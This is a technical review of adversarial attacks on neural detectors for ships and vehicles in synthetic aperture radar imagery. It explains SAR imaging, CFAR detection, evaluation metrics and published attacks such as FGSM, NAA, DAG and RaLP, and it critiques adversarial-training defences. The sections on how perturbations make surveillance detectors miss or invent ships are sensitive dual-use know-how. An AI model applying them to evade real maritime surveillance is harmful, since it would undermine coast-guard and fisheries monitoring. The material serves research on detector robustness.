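# Adversarial attacks on ship and vehicle detectors in wide-area radar images

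## How detectors search radar scenes, and what it takes to fool one

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images with microwaves. A satellite or aircraft sends pulses towards the ground and records the echoes, and software combines the echoes collected along the flight path into one high-resolution image. The radar supplies its own illumination, and microwaves pass through cloud, so it works at night and in bad weather. Coast guards, fisheries agencies and armed forces use SAR to look for ships and vehicles across areas that people could not inspect by eye. They now use neural networks for much of this search.

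Small, calculated changes to an image can make a neural network produce a wrong answer with high confidence, and researchers have shown this many times for SAR networks. Much of that work concerns classifiers, which assign a single label to a chip, a small image already cropped around one target. A surveillance system needs a detector, a model that finds targets in a scene, which is a full SAR image that often contains hundreds of millions of pixels. An attack on a detector may try to hide a real ship or add a false one. Success against a chip classifier is poor evidence that either attack would work, partly because of the radar image itself and partly because of how a detector turns it into a list of ships.

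### How the image forms

The sharpness of a radar image depends on the wavelength and the length of the antenna. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, a satellite with a wavelength of about 5 cm would need an antenna 4,250 m long to resolve 10 m on the ground. SAR avoids this by using the satellite's motion. A short antenna sends repeated pulses as it travels. While a point on the ground is in the beam, its distance from the antenna changes in a pattern that depends on where the point lies along the track. Software matches the recorded echoes to that pattern and adds them up, as though one very long antenna had received them all. Across the track, the delay of the echo gives the distance.

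The method assumes that the ground is stationary. If a ship is moving towards or away from the radar, its echoes match those expected from a different place, and the software puts it there. Figures for the Canadian satellite Radarsat-1 in *The State-of-the-Art in Ship Detection in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Crisp, 2004), a review for Australia's defence department, imply that a ship approaching the radar at 5 metres per second appears more than half a kilometre from its true position. The wake appears close to its true position, so the image can show the ship separated from its wake.

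Resolution is the smallest separation at which two objects still appear as two. Pixel spacing is the distance on the ground between neighbouring pixels in the stored image, and it is often smaller. The European Space Agency (ESA) runs the Sentinel-1 radar satellites, whose free data underlie much ship-detection research. ESA lists a resolution of 20 by 22 m and a pixel spacing of 10 by 10 m for the satellites' standard wide-swath images. According to a reply in the ESA user forum thread *Pixel Spacing and Resolution for GRDH RDTC Data*, two identical reflectors 10 m apart would appear as a single elongated one. Neighbouring pixels are therefore partly the same measurement. Many published attacks set each pixel of a stored image separately, so they can produce patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next, which is finer detail than this radar can resolve.

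### Speckle and clutter

Even a uniform patch of sea looks grainy in a SAR image. Each resolution cell contains many small reflecting surfaces whose echoes arrive slightly out of step. These echoes reinforce each other in some cells and cancel in others, producing the grainy pattern called speckle. NASA points out that, unlike true noise, speckle would be the same on a second pass under identical conditions.

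The statistics of speckle are simple. In an image without any averaging, Crisp gives the intensity $I$ of a uniform surface a negative exponential distribution,

$$p(I) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, e^{-I/\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the average intensity. The chance that a pixel exceeds $k$ times the average is then $e^{-k}$. About one pixel in 20 is more than three times as bright as the average with nothing there, and one in 22,000 is more than ten times as bright. A scene of 700 million pixels would contain some 32,000 of these tenfold specks. Processing software reduces the problem by multi-looking, which means averaging several independent measurements of the same ground and accepting a coarser image in return.

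Clutter means echoes from anything other than the objects sought. Calm water reflects the pulse away from the radar and looks black. Wind raises ripples, and those between about 1 and 40 cm long send energy back to the radar, so a windy sea looks bright. According to Crisp, the sea is brightest when the wind blows towards the radar and darkest when it blows across the line of view, and it darkens as the radar looks more obliquely. A single scene can therefore contain dark calm patches, bright squalls and sharp boundaries between them. Breaking waves, rocks, buoys and oil rigs add bright points that resemble ships.

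Ships stand out because they are made largely of flat metal sheets and because the hull forms a corner with the water. A pulse that bounces off both the hull and the water returns towards the radar, which ESA calls double bounce. Small wooden boats reflect much less and may not show up at all in coarse images.

On land, the same geometry makes vehicles harder to find, because walls and tree trunks form corners with the ground and return strong double-bounce echoes of their own. Leaves and branches scatter the pulse within the canopy, and bare soil adds the echo of a rough surface. A parked vehicle has to stand out from all of these echoes. Ship-detection systems avoid the problem by masking out the land, which a vehicle detector cannot do. The mask is imprecise, so one system that Crisp reviews applied extra tests within 2 km of the coastline, because Radarsat images and coastal maps could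 disagree by that much.

### From a scene to a list of ships

*xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) released the largest public collection of labelled scenes, 991 Sentinel-1 images that average 29,400 by 24,400 pixels. At that size, a detector has to search about 717 million pixels per scene, an area of roughly 290 by 240 km. The labelled boxes cover only 0.005% of the pixels. Most of the vessels are under 40 m long, so at 10 m pixel spacing they span four pixels or fewer from bow to stern, apart from some spreading of the echo.

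The traditional way to find ships and vehicles in radar images is constant false alarm rate detection, or CFAR. For each pixel, the software averages the brightness of a surrounding ring of background pixels and flags the pixel if it exceeds that average by a set margin. The average leaves out a guard ring next to the pixel, so that the rest of a long ship does not count as background. The margin comes from a statistical model of the clutter and is meant to flag the same small fraction of empty pixels everywhere, on both rough and calm water. The ship detector in *StreamAZ* (2026), a system for forming SAR images line by line, also discards any group of fewer than three flagged pixels, since isolated ones are mostly speckle.

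CFAR takes little computation and needs no training. It makes errors when the sea doesn't fit its model, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RSTNet*, name strong wind and heavy rain as the usual causes of both false alarms and missed ships. It also can't tell a ship from a rock of the right brightness. Paolo and colleagues add that CFAR is hard to automate on a large scale because scenes differ in their statistics, and they give this as a reason to prefer neural networks. But a CFAR program, with a neural network to filter its output, supplied all the labels in the training portion of xView3-SAR, so a network trained on that portion learns in part from what CFAR could find.

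Memory limits usually prevent a neural detector from processing a whole scene at full resolution, so software first cuts the scene into tiles. *Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2025) used tiles of 640 by 640 pixels. At that size, an average xView3 scene yields about 1,800 tiles, or about 2,800 if neighbouring tiles overlap by a fifth of their width. Tiles overlap because an edge may cut a ship in half, and the neighbouring tile then has a good chance of containing the whole ship. *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) describes the remaining steps for drone images. The detector runs on each tile separately, and software then places the boxes back in the full image and merges duplicates.

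Within a tile, a detector computes a large number of candidate boxes. Each has a position and size, a class such as "ship", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. One-stage detectors, among them the widely used YOLO family, compute all of this in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose promising regions and then examine each one. In both designs several candidates usually land on the same ship, and two operations reduce them to one:

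- A confidence threshold removes every box whose score is too low.
- Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes all others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. (The "suppression" in the name of NMS is ordinary housekeeping and has nothing to do with suppression attacks, which appear below.)

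In a working system, an attacker who fools the detection network still has other checks to deal with. *Satellite Imagery and AI* (Beukema, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) describes the models behind Skylight, a free ship-monitoring service from the Allen Institute for AI. Skylight produced 54,713 Sentinel-1 detections in one week of April 2025. Its Sentinel-1 model is a Faster R-CNN that receives older images of the same place along with the new one, so it can learn that an object always in the same spot is probably a platform or an island. Software then removes detections that coincide with known offshore structures, and users get a small picture of every remaining detection to check.

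Detectors also make many mistakes when nobody is attacking them. The usual score for full scenes is F1, which combines the share of reported ships that are real with the share of real ships reported. Beukema and colleagues report an F1 of 82.7% for their Sentinel-1 model. The winner of Paolo and colleagues' xView3-SAR competition reached 77% overall but only 53% within 2 km of the shore. A ship close to a rocky coast has a fair chance of going undetected without any adversarial pattern.

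### What the attacker has to change

Let $x$ be the image and $\delta$ the attacker's change to it. A classifier computes one score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest. If the correct label is $y$, the attacker needs

$$\text{label}(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

It is enough for any one wrong label to overtake the right one.

A detector gives the attacker two quite different goals. Suppression means making it miss a real object. Let $B$ be the set of candidate boxes that would count as finding a particular ship, $s_b$ the score of box $b$, and $\tau$ the confidence threshold. Suppression then requires

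$$\max_{b \in B} \; s_b(x+\delta) < \tau,$$

so every box in the set has to end up below the threshold. Fabrication means making the detector report an object that is not there. Here the relevant set $E$ contains the candidate boxes on a stretch of empty background, and the attacker needs

$$\max_{b \in E} \; s_b(x+\delta) \geq \tau.$$

A single box above the threshold will do.

In a small example of what "every box" involves, three boxes A, B and C lie on one ship. The threshold is 0.5, and the boxes overlap enough for NMS to treat them as duplicates.

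| | Box A | Box B | Box C | What the detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | One ship, score 0.9 |
| Attacker lowers A | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | One ship, score 0.7 |
| Attacker lowers A and B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | One ship, score 0.6 |
| Attacker lowers all three | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Nothing |

Without an attack, non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps box A and deletes boxes B and C. If an attack lowers A's score to 0.3, the threshold removes A, but then NMS no longer deletes B, so the detector still reports the ship with a somewhat lower score. An attacker who looks only at the original final output might miss this, because it shows only A.

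The many boxes a detector computes for one ship draw on the same pixels and much of the same internal calculation, so a change that lowers one box's score tends to lower the rest. *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ordinary photographs, with full access to each model and the freedom to alter any pixel. Its method selects the best candidate boxes for each object, lowers their scores for the correct class and raises their score for "background", while dragging their corners towards the corner of the image. Faster R-CNN's accuracy on the COCO photograph collection fell from 51% to 0.4%, on the mAP50 measure explained below, and none of the nine detectors attacked kept more than 5.5%. The number of boxes therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker with this much control, but these results don't show whether it helps against one with less.

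Fabrication needs only one false box, which makes it look a little easier than it is. A false ship is useful to an attacker only if it appears in a plausible place and gets past any filters and people that check the detector's output.

### How an attack finds the pixels to alter

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a model gives a wrong answer. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

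$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer $y$, and $\theta$ is the model's internal parameters. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient then becomes brighter or darker by the same small amount $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 2$, a pixel of brightness 120 becomes 122 or 118.

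Changing a single pixel by that amount has little effect. But an image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 of them, and the changes all push the loss in the same direction. According to the paper, networks behave almost linearly, so these small effects add up. In the paper's tests, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

An attacker who wants one particular wrong label $t$ uses the loss for that label and moves the pixels so as to reduce it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the two versions side by side:

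$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big).$$

FGSM is crude because it takes a single step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) stresses that its inventors designed it for speed and that it does not find the smallest change that works. A later refinement gets better results by taking many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and keeping the total change within $\epsilon$.

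FGSM, which was designed for classifiers, also works on one-stage detectors if its classifier loss is replaced with a detector loss that covers boxes as well as classes. Zhou and colleagues write that methods designed for classifiers cannot be applied directly to one-stage detectors, which is true if the classifier loss is kept. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) uses repeated sign-of-gradient steps against YOLOv5, a one-stage model. It also confines the change to a patch, meaning an adversarial pattern that covers only one region of the image.

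Computing a gradient normally requires the model's parameters, which a white-box attacker has and a black-box attacker lacks. Black-box attackers usually use transfer, which means they build the adversarial example on their own model and count on it to fool the target model too. A successful transfer proves less when the two models are similar. Zhang and colleagues built their patches on the medium-sized YOLOv5 and tested them on larger versions of YOLOv5 and three versions of YOLOv11. These tests are useful, but all the models come from one family, and a real operator's detector might have a different design and different training data.

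A more basic distinction is between digital attacks, which change the pixels of a stored image, and physical attacks, which change what the radar receives. A physical attack either alters how an object reflects or transmits signals to the radar, and the altered echoes are then processed into an image before any detector runs. Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024), in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, found that existing methods for generating SAR adversarial examples work on the finished two-dimensional image. Some methods take account of how radar waves scatter, but the survey classes them as only pseudo-physical because they apply this knowledge to the image rather than the imaging process.

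The distinction between digital and physical attacks matters when judging a claimed threat. Anyone who can change pixels in an operator's files has already broken into the system and could erase the ship by hand. Digital experiments are still worth running because they show how fragile a model is when the attacker has every advantage, but they don't directly measure what a ship's crew could achieve from the water.

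### Measuring the damage

Most papers on attacking detectors report a fall in mAP50, short for mean average precision at 50% overlap. To calculate it, software ranks all the detector's boxes from the test images by confidence. A box is correct if its IoU with a real object's box is at least 50% and no higher-ranked box has already claimed that object. At each step down the ranking, the software calculates precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP50 is its mean over all classes. If "ship" is the only class, mAP50 is the average precision for ships.

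Two simpler measures count errors at one fixed confidence threshold. The miss rate, which some papers call the false negative rate (FNR), is the share of real objects that the detector fails to report. False positives per image (FPPI) is the average number of false detections per test image.

Several kinds of failure can lower mAP50. In the table's example, there are ten test images with one ship in each, and before any attack the detector finds all ten ships and reports nothing else. The table gives the three measures after each of four attacks, assuming every reported box is above the confidence threshold.

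| Effect of the attack | mAP50 | Miss rate | FPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Five ships vanish | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Five boxes slide too far off their ships | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten false ships appear, scored above the real ones | 50% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ten false ships appear, scored below the real ones | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |

The three attacks that halve mAP50 would affect a coast guard very differently. If the detector misses five of the ten ships, those five go unreported. If five boxes are displaced, the operator still gets a marker close to every ship, although mAP50 counts each displaced box as both a miss and a false alarm (the table assumes that these boxes score below the correct ones). If ten false ships score above the real ones, precision never exceeds 10 in 20, but the detector still reports every real ship. The attack in the bottom row is the biggest problem for anyone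 who relies on mAP50 alone, because it adds ten false ships for the operator to investigate without changing the score. These false ships rank below the real ones, so the detector has already found every real ship at full precision before the false ones lower it.

Displaced boxes are a particular problem for small ships. If a ship's box is four pixels square and the reported box is one pixel too far right and one too far down, the two share 9 pixels out of a combined 23. The IoU is 39%, so the ship counts as missed under mAP50. Zhao and colleagues also point out that minor position errors sharply reduce the overlap for ships of a few pixels.

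The measures also rank attacks differently in real results. Zhang and colleagues compared their patch with older ones on a set of SAR ship images. Among the older patches, DPatch lowered mAP50 from 97.9% to 90.4%, while RobustDPatch lowered it only to 92.2%. DPatch was the stronger attack by that measure, but the detector missed more ships under RobustDPatch (8.7%, against 6.5% under DPatch) and reported more false ones (about 14 per hundred images, against 5).

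FPPI depends on the size of the image. The images in that experiment were 256 pixels square, and without an attack the detector averaged 0.043 false ships in each. An average xView3 scene has room for nearly 11,000 such images. At the same rate, the detector would report around 470 false ships per scene, though probably fewer in practice because real scenes include long stretches of empty sea.

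## Perturbing the whole image: the 2023 experiment on the SSDD ship dataset

In *SAR Image Ship Target Detection Adversarial Attack and Defence Generalization Research*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested one of the early attacks on a neural ship detector for radar images. They had full access to the network and could alter every pixel of the stored images. Their noise-adaptive attack (NAA) cut the detector's mean average precision (mAP) from 97.88% to 11.86%. After retraining the detector on attacked images, they reported an mAP of 96.82%. The drop shows that the detector is fragile, though not in a way that a ship could exploit, and the recovery is weak evidence that the defence works.

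The images came from the SAR Ship Detection Dataset (SSDD), a public collection. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *A SAR Ship Detection Method Based on Adversarial Training* that it contains 1,160 images and 2,456 ships.

### How the noise-adaptive attack works

NAA combines gradient ascent, which FGSM performs in a single step, with a search through random noise. It runs in a loop:

1. **Climb the gradient.** The software moves the image $X$ in the direction that raises the detector's loss $L$:

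$$X_t = X_{t-1} + \ell \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial X_{t-1}}.$$

The step size $\ell$ adapts during the attack, following AdaGrad, an optimisation method that takes smaller steps where past gradients have been large. Gao and colleagues give old gradients less weight than recent ones.

2. **Draw noise.** The software generates many noise patterns from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of zero, so the average brightness of the image hardly changes. The spread is small enough to keep the total change under a set limit.

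3. **Keep the worst.** It adds each pattern $\eta$ to the current image $I_{t-1}$, runs the detector $f$, and keeps the pattern that gives the highest loss against the correct answer $y$:

$$\eta_t = \arg\max_{\eta} \; L\big(f(I_{t-1}+\eta),\, y\big).$$

If the loss is 2.0 and three patterns would change it to 2.1, 1.9 and 2.4, the software keeps the third pattern and continues from there. The loop ends when the detector makes a mistake, such as missing a ship, reporting one that isn't there or placing a box far from its target.

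Gao and colleagues chose Gaussian noise because they consider it close to the noise in real SAR images. That is reasonable for noise added by the receiver, but speckle grows with the brightness of the surface, so it varies far more on a bright hull than on dark water.

### What the scores show

Gao and colleagues compared NAA with random noise and four existing attacks. AdvGAN trains a second network to produce the perturbation. SI-NI and TIM are multi-step variants of FGSM, and TIM also smooths the gradient before each step. All figures are percentages.

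| Change to the images | mAP | Success rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.88 | 0 | 97.02 | 97.62 |
| Random noise | 93.58 | 6.2 | 93.12 | 93.36 |
| FGSM | 19.21 | 79.23 | 18.65 | 19.12 |
| AdvGAN | 17.32 | 80.18 | 16.53 | 17.12 |
| SI-NI | 16.12 | 82.69 | 15.52 | 15.68 |
| TIM | 14.87 | 84.76 | 14.32 | 14.65 |
| NAA | 11.86 | 82.5 | 11.27 | 11.83 |

Random noise lowered the detector's mAP by 4.3 points, and FGSM lowered it by nearly 79. A simple calculation shows how the effects of two faint patterns can differ so much. Suppose an image has 65,536 pixels, each with the same influence on the loss, and each pixel changes by the same small amount. An attacker who knows the gradient can change every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so all 65,536 effects add up. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, typically leaving a total of about 256,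 the square root of 65,536. The random pattern's effect is therefore about 256 times smaller, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. This means a detector may tolerate random noise well and still fail badly under FGSM.

By the same arithmetic, most of NAA's strength probably comes from gradient ascent, because the best of 1,000 random patterns would be only about three times as strong as a typical one. Gao and colleagues did not test the two stages separately.

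The paper also gives no perturbation sizes. It states that none of the changes are visible to the naked eye and that NAA's are the smallest, but without figures nobody can check whether the attacks were compared at equal strength. NAA's lead over FGSM might partly reflect a stronger perturbation. NAA also wasn't the best attack by every measure. Its success rate was 82.5%, while TIM's was 84.76% and SI-NI's was slightly higher than NAA's. The paper does not define "success rate", so it is hard to say why the two rankings differ.

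Precision and recall show, as mAP does not, that the detector kept producing boxes under NAA. It produced about 105 for every 100 real ships, compared with about 101 without an attack, but only 12 of the 105 were correct. Some of the wrong boxes may have been misplaced detections of real ships, as in several of the paper's sample images, where the box has shifted sharply but still contains the ship. The published figures don't separate these boxes from false alarms elsewhere in the image.

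### Why a ship could not do this

NAA changes an image after the radar's software has formed it, and most of the pixels it changes may show open water. At Sentinel-1's 10 m spacing, a tile of 640 by 640 pixels covers about 41 square kilometres. A crew could not reproduce such a pattern physically by altering their own ship, because they would have to make the sea slightly brighter in one 10 m square and slightly darker in the next over that whole area.

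Timing is just as big an obstacle, because NAA computes its pattern for one finished image, including that image's particular waves and speckle. A crew would need the pattern before the satellite took the picture. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a study of car detection in optical aerial images, assumes a more limited attacker, who can alter only a patch on the car's roof and has to design it without seeing the test images.

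It is unknown how much NAA depends on perturbing the water around the ships, but it could be a lot. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) concludes that networks for classifying SAR targets rely too heavily on the background. If ship detectors do too, NAA would be much less effective for an attacker who could change only the ship's own pixels.

The attack makes sense for an intruder in the operator's computers. They would need a copy of the detector and permission to overwrite images after the radar's software forms them and before the detector reads them. Software for recognising targets in SAR images commonly runs either on board the radar platform or in a data centre, according to *ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated paper with the same short title. The intruder would have to get into one of these.

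Gao and colleagues mention the vulnerability of satellite communications as a reason for concern. But an attacker who broke into the link could add the perturbation directly only if the link carried finished images. If it carried raw echoes, the attacker would have to work out which changes to the echoes would produce the perturbation, and each echo contributes to many pixels. An attacker who could overwrite finished images could erase the ship instead of using NAA, which leaves it visible to any analyst who looks.

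### Testing the defence

Gao and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which adds attacked images with correct labels to the training data. The retrained detector scored 95.94% with FGSM images, 96.42% with SI-NI images and 96.82% with NAA images. The team compared these scores with the earlier ones under attack and concluded that the defence had worked.

It is unclear which test images produced the 96.82%. If they were clean, the score is about one point below the original detector's and does not measure resistance to attack. If they carried perturbations computed from the original detector, the score shows only that the new detector resists those perturbations. Retraining changes the network's parameters and therefore its gradient, so the old pattern no longer raises the loss as effectively as a new one could. A real attacker would compute a new pattern against the retrained detector,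 and Gao and colleagues do not describe testing this.

Researchers call an attack of this kind adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence, and considers attempting one a necessary part of proposing any defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls tests without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Even attempting one may not be enough, since Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had attempted such tests. The 96.82% is best read as an upper limit on what the retrained detector might score against a new attack.

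In a second experiment, the detector was trained on a smaller share of the data and tested on a separate set of unaltered images. It scored 79.02% with ordinary training, 79.03% after training with FGSM images and 84.58% after training with NAA images. The gain of about 5.5 points with NAA is real progress if it holds up, but only in accuracy on unaltered images.

*Research on an Adversarial Attack Noise Enhancement Data Method*, a 2022 conference paper by the same group, reports the same scores of 79.02% and 79.03%, but with 40% of the data used for training instead of the 50% given in the 2023 paper. Two different splits are very unlikely to give scores that match to two decimal places, so at least one of the papers probably describes its set-up incorrectly.

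The 2023 paper also confuses two kinds of attack. In places it describes NAA as a way to corrupt a detector by inserting, altering or deleting training data. That is data poisoning, which *Securing AI Systems* (2025) defines as putting malicious data into a training set to reduce a model's accuracy or cause particular misbehaviour. But NAA's formulas describe a test-time attack, which alters the image and leaves the trained detector unchanged, so the attacker needs access to each new image rather than to the training data.

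The two also differ in how easily an operator would notice them. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on the poisoning of military object detectors, points out that normal testing would expose a detector that fails on an entire class. An operator would be very unlikely to deploy a ship detector with an mAP of 12%.

### Attacked images as extra training data

Li and colleagues, at China's Naval Submarine Academy, set out to get the gain in ordinary accuracy. Labelled SAR images are scarce, and they treat adversarial examples as a way to make more of them. Their training method looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

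$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(\theta, x, y) + \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The first term is the loss on a clean image $x$ with correct answer $y$. The second is the highest loss that a small change $\delta$ to that image can cause, where $S$ is the set of permitted changes. The software takes several steps up the gradient to find a harmful $\delta$, then one step down to improve the detector. At each stage it attacks either the classification or the position of the boxes, whichever has the larger loss.

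Li and colleagues tested four detectors on three datasets, and the table gives the detectors' average mAP50. The standard methods are eight common ways of creating extra training images, such as erasing parts of an image or blending two together.

| Dataset | Detectors' built-in methods | Average of eight standard methods | Best standard method | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDD | 89% | 85% | 91% | 93% |
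| SAR-Ship-Dataset | 85% | 83% | 88% | 93% |
| AIR-SARShip | 74% | 72% | 79% | 89% |

The headline gains of 8, 10 and 17 points are measured against the average of the eight standard methods, which did worse than the detectors' built-in methods on all three datasets. Against the best standard method, the gains are 2, 5 and 10 points. On SSDD, one detector did better with blended images (97%) than with adversarial training (95%). Much of the large gain on AIR-SARShip comes from YOLOv3, which rose from 46% to 73%. Adversarial training still appears to help, since it beat the built-in methods for every detector on every dataset.

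Li and colleagues describe their detector as more robust, but these scores all measure its accuracy on clean images, not attacked ones. The design itself favours clean images, because the network keeps separate internal scaling statistics for clean and attacked images during training and uses only the clean-image statistics afterwards.

### Adversarial training under attack, 2025–2026

Recent studies that test models under attack address related problems. *RAFS-Net* (2025) used adversarial training for ship surveillance and reported an average mAP gain of about 9.1% on a benchmark of attacked images, but these were visible-light images rather than radar. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained classifiers on radar chips of vehicles and ships and measured their accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), a many-step version of FGSM, computed against the trained model itself. The 2023 paper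 lacks this kind of test, although theirs was on classifiers rather than detectors.

Results for vehicle chips are mixed. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) reports that a defended classifier kept over 90% accuracy under weak perturbations and over 60% under stronger ones. In *Optimal adversarial sample generation method in SAR ATR*, Su, Quan and colleagues report an attack that kept accuracy at or below 29% under six defence strategies. None of these four studies tested an adversarially trained SAR ship detector against a fresh attack.

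Even a detector that passed such a test might be vulnerable to other attacks. *AdROD* (2026), which studies detectors for self-driving cars, found that adversarial training is less effective when the attack differs from those used in training. In *PBCAT* (2025), which used ordinary photographs, a detector trained with patches reached an mAP50 of 58.0% under a patch attack, 28.1 points higher than the same design trained against faint noise over the whole image. Training on NAA images would prepare a ship detector for whole-image attacks, which require access to the operator's files.

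## Perturbing only the object: the 2024 region-adaptive attack

A ship's crew can't alter the open water around them, so an attack that changes only the ship's own pixels is a little closer to something they could attempt. Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe such an attack on SAR detectors, called RaLP, in *A Region-Adaptive Local Perturbation-Based Method for Generating Adversarial Examples*. RaLP places the perturbation on parts of each object where speckle is weaker, and fits its size to the object. They report that it lowered the detection accuracy of YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, by 29.0% on SSDD, 29.9% on SAR-Ship-Dataset and 32.3% on AIR-SARShip. RaLP is still a digital attack, and these results do little to show whether a pattern made for one radar pass would work on the next.

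### Earlier attacks on candidate boxes

Two attacks designed for ordinary photographs show how researchers first dealt with a detector's many candidate boxes.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced dense adversary generation (DAG) in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. DAG gives every candidate box $t_n$ that has a correct label $l_n$ a wrong label $l'_n$ to aim for. It then changes the image $x$ to reduce

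$$\sum_n \big[f_{l_n}(x,t_n) - f_{l'_n}(x,t_n)\big],$$

where $f_l(x,t)$ is the detector's score for label $l$ in box $t$. Each step counts only the boxes that still have the correct label, so no effort goes into boxes that are already wrong. The loop stops when none are left or when it reaches a set number of steps.

A two-stage detector may propose different boxes once the image has changed, and could still detect the object through one of them. DAG therefore attacks a denser set of overlapping proposals than the detector would normally keep. When Xie and colleagues computed the perturbation on the detector they were attacking, one version of Faster R-CNN fell from a mean average precision of about 69% to 6%. But it still scored about 66% when they used a perturbation computed on a Faster R-CNN with a different internal network.

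Robust adversarial perturbation (RAP), from *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018), attacks the region proposal network, the part of a two-stage detector that suggests where objects might be. It minimises

$$\sum_j z_j \Big[\log s_j + \lVert b_j - \tau \rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $s_j$ is the confidence that proposal $j$ contains an object, $b_j$ is the network's corrections to the box's position and size, and $\tau$ is a set of badly wrong corrections. The switch $z_j$ is 1 for confident proposals that overlap a real object and 0 for all others. Lowering the first term makes the network less confident that an object is present, and lowering the second makes the box's position and size wrong. Many two-stage detectors use similar proposal networks, so RAP can work without knowledge of the second stage.

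Duan and colleagues describe DAG as slow, because it works through the candidate boxes repeatedly, and RAP as only moderately effective. RAP also has no direct target in YOLOv3, which has no separate proposal network. Some of RAP's inventors later addressed this kind of limit in *TransRPN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021), which describes perturbations that transfer between Faster R-CNN, YOLO and SSD, another one-stage design.

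### Why speckle matters to an attacker

DAG and RAP can treat the background of a photograph as fixed. In a radar image, much of the fine detail is speckle, which repeats only under identical conditions. Conditions are never identical on two passes over the sea, because the waves have moved and the ship has usually moved or turned, so the next image of the same ship has new speckle.

This is a problem for any attack that follows the gradient, because the gradient depends on the image, speckle included. Suppose an attacker computes an FGSM pattern from one image. On the next image, some of its changes will push the loss the wrong way. If all pixels have equal influence and a share $p$ of the changes still push the right way, the pattern keeps a fraction

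$$2p - 1$$

of its original effect on the loss, so long as the changes are small. At 80% agreement it keeps 60% of the effect, at 60% agreement only 20%, and at 50% nothing.

Speckle can therefore defeat the pattern without masking it, if it changes the detector's internal response enough that the old directions no longer apply. How much this happens in real ship detectors has to be measured, and it probably varies between them.

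One remedy, suggested by attacks on SAR classifiers, is to vary the speckle while computing the perturbation, so that the attack doesn't rely on one speckle pattern. *Speckle-Variant Attack* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) rebuilds the speckle at every step and confines the perturbation to the object. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024) also apply random speckle changes in *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM*. They report black-box success rates 3% to 55% higher than existing attacks on a set of vehicle chips, and 6% to 57.5% higher on a set of ship chips. Their method also changes how the attack follows the gradient, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the speckle changes. The gain is also in transfer between models, not between radar passes.

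### How RaLP works

RaLP takes another route and tries to keep the perturbation and the speckle apart. It has two modules, which handle three tasks:

1. **Filter the image.** The local perturbation generator (LPG) first filters the original image to weaken the speckle, so that less of the grain finds its way into the perturbation.
2. **Choose where to put it.** The LPG then adds the perturbation only to areas of the object where speckle is weaker.
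3. **Fit the size.** The adaptive perturbation optimiser (APO) adjusts the perturbed area to the size and shape of each object.

In symbols, a local attack of this kind produces

$$x' = x + M \odot \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $M$ is a mask, equal to 1 in the chosen area and 0 everywhere else. The sign $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so nothing outside the mask changes. The LPG supplies $\delta$ and the APO controls the extent of $M$.

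Adapting the patch to each ship helps because a fixed size would be too large for some ships and too small for others. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels would cover a ship of 8 by 8 pixels completely and spill onto 336 pixels of water. On a ship of 60 by 15 pixels, the same patch could cover at most a third of the hull. Researchers attacking aircraft detectors in optical images had already scaled their patches to each aircraft.

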